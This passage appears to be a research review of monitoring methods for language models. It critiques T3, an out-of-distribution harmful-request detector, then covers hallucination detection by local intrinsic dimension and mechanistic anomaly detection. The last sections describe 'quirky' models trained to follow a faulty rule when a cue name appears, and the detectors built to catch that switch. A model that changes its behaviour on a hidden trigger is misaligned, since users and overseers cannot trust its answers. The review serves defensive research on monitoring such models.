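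Ganguly and colleagues also apply out-of-distribution detection to harmful requests. Their method, T3, learns only from acceptable text and flags whatever departs from it. T3 passes each text through three separate sentence encoders and scales the resulting vectors to length one. Because it does not use the hidden states of the monitored language model, it can monitor a model whose internal activations are inaccessible, but it cannot detect that a particular model processes a text in an unusual way.

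For each encoder, T3 compares a new text with the reference set using four measures based on neighbourhoods.

| Measure | Neighbourhood used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | A ball around each reference text, reaching its *k*-th nearest reference text | 1 if the new text lies in at least one ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | The same balls | The number of balls containing the new text, divided by *k* times the number of reference texts |
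| Recall | A ball around the new text, reaching its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the batch being tested | The share of reference texts inside the ball |
| Coverage | The same ball | 1 if the ball contains any reference text, otherwise 0 |

T3 computes four measures with each of three encoders, which gives 12 numbers per text. It splits the reference texts into two halves and compares one with the other to find out which values are normal. It then models these values with either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of them. A text whose 12 numbers fit this model badly gets a high score.

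The main reference set has about 40,000 texts. The main text lists three sources of instructions and conversations (Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant), while the appendix adds a fourth, Anthropic's hh-rlhf. The difference matters because Ganguly and colleagues say the acceptable responses in hh-rlhf contain extensive toxic content.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The T3 paper compares its method with general OOD detectors, commercial moderation services and classifiers trained on labelled harmful text. The table gives results for the version of T3 that uses a support vector machine, for plain k-NN distance, and for DuoGuard, one of the trained classifiers.

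| Harmful texts | T3, AUROC | T3, published error rate | k-NN, AUROC | DuoGuard, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (social media posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% | 0.803 | 0.827 |
| Civil Comments (online comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% | 0.800 | 0.879 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.958 | 17.3% | 0.425 | 0.824 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 58.5% | 0.560 | 0.801 |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 0.608 | 87.6% | 0.221 | 0.853 |
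| XSTest (borderline requests) | 0.580 | 87.6% | 0.450 | 0.842 |

T3 did very well on offensive posts and comments but much worse on most collections of requests. DuoGuard was clearly better than T3 on BeaverTails and XSTest. Plain k-NN distance had an AUROC below 0.5 on three of the four collections of requests, which means that harmful requests usually scored as more ordinary than new acceptable texts. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC below 0.5 on all four.

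The error rates that Ganguly and colleagues report for T3 appear to be the share of harmful texts it misses when it accepts 95% of safe ones, which is FPR95 as defined in the first section. The paper instead defines the error rate as the share of safe texts that T3 flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones, but the reported figures don't fit that definition. In a test with 250 safe texts and 46 attacks, the reported rate of 4.35% matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of the safe texts. In another with 1,500 safe texts and 600 toxic ones, the rate of 22.17% matches 133 of the 600 toxic texts but, again, no whole number of the safe ones.

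If so, T3 raises false alarms on 5% of safe texts in every test, and the large reduction in false alarms that the paper claims is really a reduction in missed harmful texts.

The paper also overstates the reduction. It claims a 37-fold improvement over the best rival on OffensEval, comparing T3's 2.0% with DuoGuard's 75.2%. Perspective API, a commercial moderation service, had a rate of 51.7% on the same posts, so the reduction is about 26-fold. On Civil Comments, Perspective API did slightly better than T3, at 14.1% against 17.2%.

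### The role of the test batch

Much of T3's advantage comes from recall and coverage, which depend on the other texts in the test batch. In an experiment on four test sets, the error rate was between 0.1% and 1.6% with all four measures but between 21% and 35% with precision and density alone.

The batch can change a text's score even if the text and the reference set stay the same. Suppose an insult is 0.8 from the nearest reference text, and *k* = 5. In a batch of similar insults, its fifth-nearest neighbour in the batch might be 0.5 away. The ball then contains no reference texts, so coverage is 0 and the insult looks unusual. In a batch of mostly ordinary requests, that neighbour might be 0.9 away. Coverage is then 1, as for many acceptable texts.

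The paper's theory assumes that each batch comes entirely from one distribution. A deployed service receives a few harmful requests among many ordinary ones, so the experiment that used only precision and density may be a better guide to how well detection would work there. A more direct test would place each harmful text in a batch of ordinary requests and measure detection again.

T3's performance also depends on the encoder. When Ganguly and colleagues repeated the OffensEval test with a 4-billion-parameter encoder, T3's error rate rose from 2.0% to 41.1%. T3 still did better than the general OOD detectors, but the increase is large for a method they describe as robust to the choice of encoder.

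### The cost of monitoring

T3 can check a response while the language model is still writing it. Ganguly and colleagues added it to vLLM, a program for running language models, and checked the text about every 20 words. The checks increased the time needed to generate responses from 6.34 to 6.44 seconds for 500 prompts (1.5%) and from 38.0 to 40.3 seconds for 5,000 prompts (6%).

These measurements used OPT-125M, a very small language model with 125 million parameters, while one of T3's three encoders has about 600 million. A larger language model takes longer to generate text, which could reduce T3's relative overhead, but it also leaves less spare capacity on the same processor. The runtime test used 1,000 reference texts, far fewer than the 40,000 used for the main detection results, and did not measure accuracy.

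### Whether T3 detects harm or style

In the main tests, the harmful texts come from the benchmarks and the safe ones from the instruction collections, so a detector can succeed by distinguishing social media posts from instructions. To rule this out, the researchers would have to test harmless posts from the same sites and match the texts for length. None of the reported comparisons matches for length.

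Topic and language could have similar effects. T3 had an AUROC above 0.99 on policy violations involving computer code and human resources, but these results do not show that it accepts harmless requests about the same subjects. In a test of harmful prompts in 14 languages, its AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982. It did as well in English as in the other languages, so harmful prompts can score high without being in an unfamiliar language. But the high scores for harmful Japanese prompts could still come partly from the language, unless harmless Japanese prompts get low scores.

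Some tests control for these differences better. OR-Bench contains safe prompts that language models often refuse because they look harmful. Ganguly and colleagues used 3,500 of these as the reference set and tested T3 on other safe prompts of this kind and on 600 toxic ones. The two versions of T3 had AUROCs of 0.911 and 0.934, so T3 can detect some differences even when the safe prompts also concern sensitive subjects. T3 missed at least 22% of the toxic prompts, compared with 15% for LlamaGuard 3, a trained safety classifier.

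The researchers also tested T3 on 46 attacks that disguise harmful requests as questions from a student. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 with 1,250 ordinary instructions as the reference set. They take this as evidence that T3 can detect attacks designed to look harmless. However, all the attacks came from one method and may share a recognisable style, so harmless questions in that style would be a better comparison than ordinary instructions.

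The test that matched topic and style most closely used pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, in which people had preferred one response to the other. T3 and all the other methods had an AUROC of about 0.5. This is a harsh test, because the two responses may differ by only a word and the rejected one is not always much more harmful. Together with the low scores on BeaverTails and XSTest, this result suggests that T3 depends heavily on harmful text differing in ways other than its harmfulness.

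### Why a wrong answer need not follow an unusual question

A language model can answer a common question wrongly and an unusual one correctly. It can also give both right and wrong answers to the same question, because it chooses each token partly at random. Any score computed from the question alone is the same for every answer to that question, so it cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

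Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, treat detecting wrong answers as similar to OOD detection but discuss the difference between the two. They sample 20 answers to each question and count the model as reliable on it only if at least 18 are acceptable. Their method combines several measures of how much the sampled answers agree. It doesn't use hidden states, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

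### Local dimension and truthfulness

*Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024) instead uses the model's hidden state after it has written an answer. The paper suggests that a wrong answer mixes patterns from the human question and the model's own text, which should raise the intrinsic dimension around the answer's representation.

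They generated 2,000 answers for each of four question-answering datasets with two versions of Llama 2. For each answer, they took the last token's vector at a middle layer and estimated the dimension from its 500 nearest neighbours, using Levina and Bickel's formula. A corrected version repeats the estimate with different numbers of neighbours and extrapolates to a radius of zero. To choose a layer without labels, they took the one just after the layer with the highest total dimension.

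The next table gives the average AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Score | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Local dimension, corrected | 0.746 | 0.764 |
| Local dimension, standard formula | 0.737 | 0.751 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.694 | 0.736 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.614 | 0.618 |

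Semantic entropy measures how widely ten sampled answers differ in meaning. Local dimension needs only one answer and did better on average, but the advantage is modest. An AUROC of 0.75 means that in about a quarter of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the method rates the right answer as more likely to be wrong.

Topic is unlikely to explain the whole result, because each test compares right and wrong answers within one dataset, and taking the neighbours from a different dataset changed the AUROC by −0.04 to +0.02.

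Answer length and format are harder to rule out. Yin and colleagues count an answer as correct if it overlaps enough with a reference answer under ROUGE-L, a measure based on shared sequences of words. In the usual form of ROUGE-L, extra words lower the score, so a correct twelve-word answer can fall below the threshold if the reference is just "James Coburn". Yin and colleagues report similar results with other ways of judging correctness, but their main comparison does not control for length.

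A detector that uses the last token could also be partly detecting whether the text has come to a natural end. The estimated dimension fell sharply near the end of human-written answers but not near the end of the model's wrong answers.

It is also doubtful that the score measures local dimension. Even 500 neighbours are a quarter of the sample, and detection was best when the neighbourhood included almost all the answers. With neighbourhoods this large, isolated points get high estimates. For example, an answer with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has an estimated dimension of 1.3. Adding 10 to each distance raises the estimate to 6.4, although the neighbours may be arranged in the same way. The score may therefore detect wrong answers simply because they lie further from the others. Comparing it with k-NN distance could test this.

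### Unusual internal reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons, without specifying those reasons in advance. For example, a model might give most users its best answer but use a faulty shortcut when a certain cue appears. The user's question may look ordinary, so the detector examines the model's activations.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes an early test on models trained to answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" appears. The detector learns only from easy questions with Alice and must then distinguish hard questions with Bob from hard questions with Alice, so difficulty alone cannot separate the two groups. It collects the outputs of simple classifiers attached to each layer and measures their Mahalanobis distance from the outputs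 for the easy examples.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, noticed that the name Bob was absent from the detector's reference set in this design, so the detector could succeed just by flagging a new word. They replaced Alice and Bob with two groups of 16 names and tested on names that were also absent from the reference set. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, the AUROC stayed the same or fell, often by a large amount, on every task except modular addition. Part of the earlier success had therefore come from the name itself.

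Johnston and colleagues then compared many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Local outlier factor averaged an AUROC of 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, slightly better than Mahalanobis distance at 0.816 and 0.741. A detector that could also use unlabelled test inputs reached 0.936 and 0.791. The task mattered more than the choice between local outlier factor and Mahalanobis distance, whose results had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers.

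The next table gives the AUROC averaged over all detectors on four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The detectors did poorly on some other tasks because Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently. On the population and sentiment tasks, Llama had learned the difference, but the detectors still performed close to chance. In the population task, the correct answer was always "true" in the easy examples with Alice-like names and always "false" in the hard ones. This also made detection difficult, because even normal test inputs differed greatly from the detector's reference set.

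In these tests, the detector seems to respond to the model's switch to the faulty rule, or to the kind of name that triggers it, whether or not the answer is wrong. The faulty rule gives the correct answer on some questions. On Mistral, local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.841 on those questions and 0.807 on questions where the rule gives a wrong answer. On Llama, the figures were 0.763 and 0.768. To find out whether the detector responds to the switch or to the names, researchers could train a model to recognise both groups of names but answer correctly for both, then check whether the detector still flags one group.
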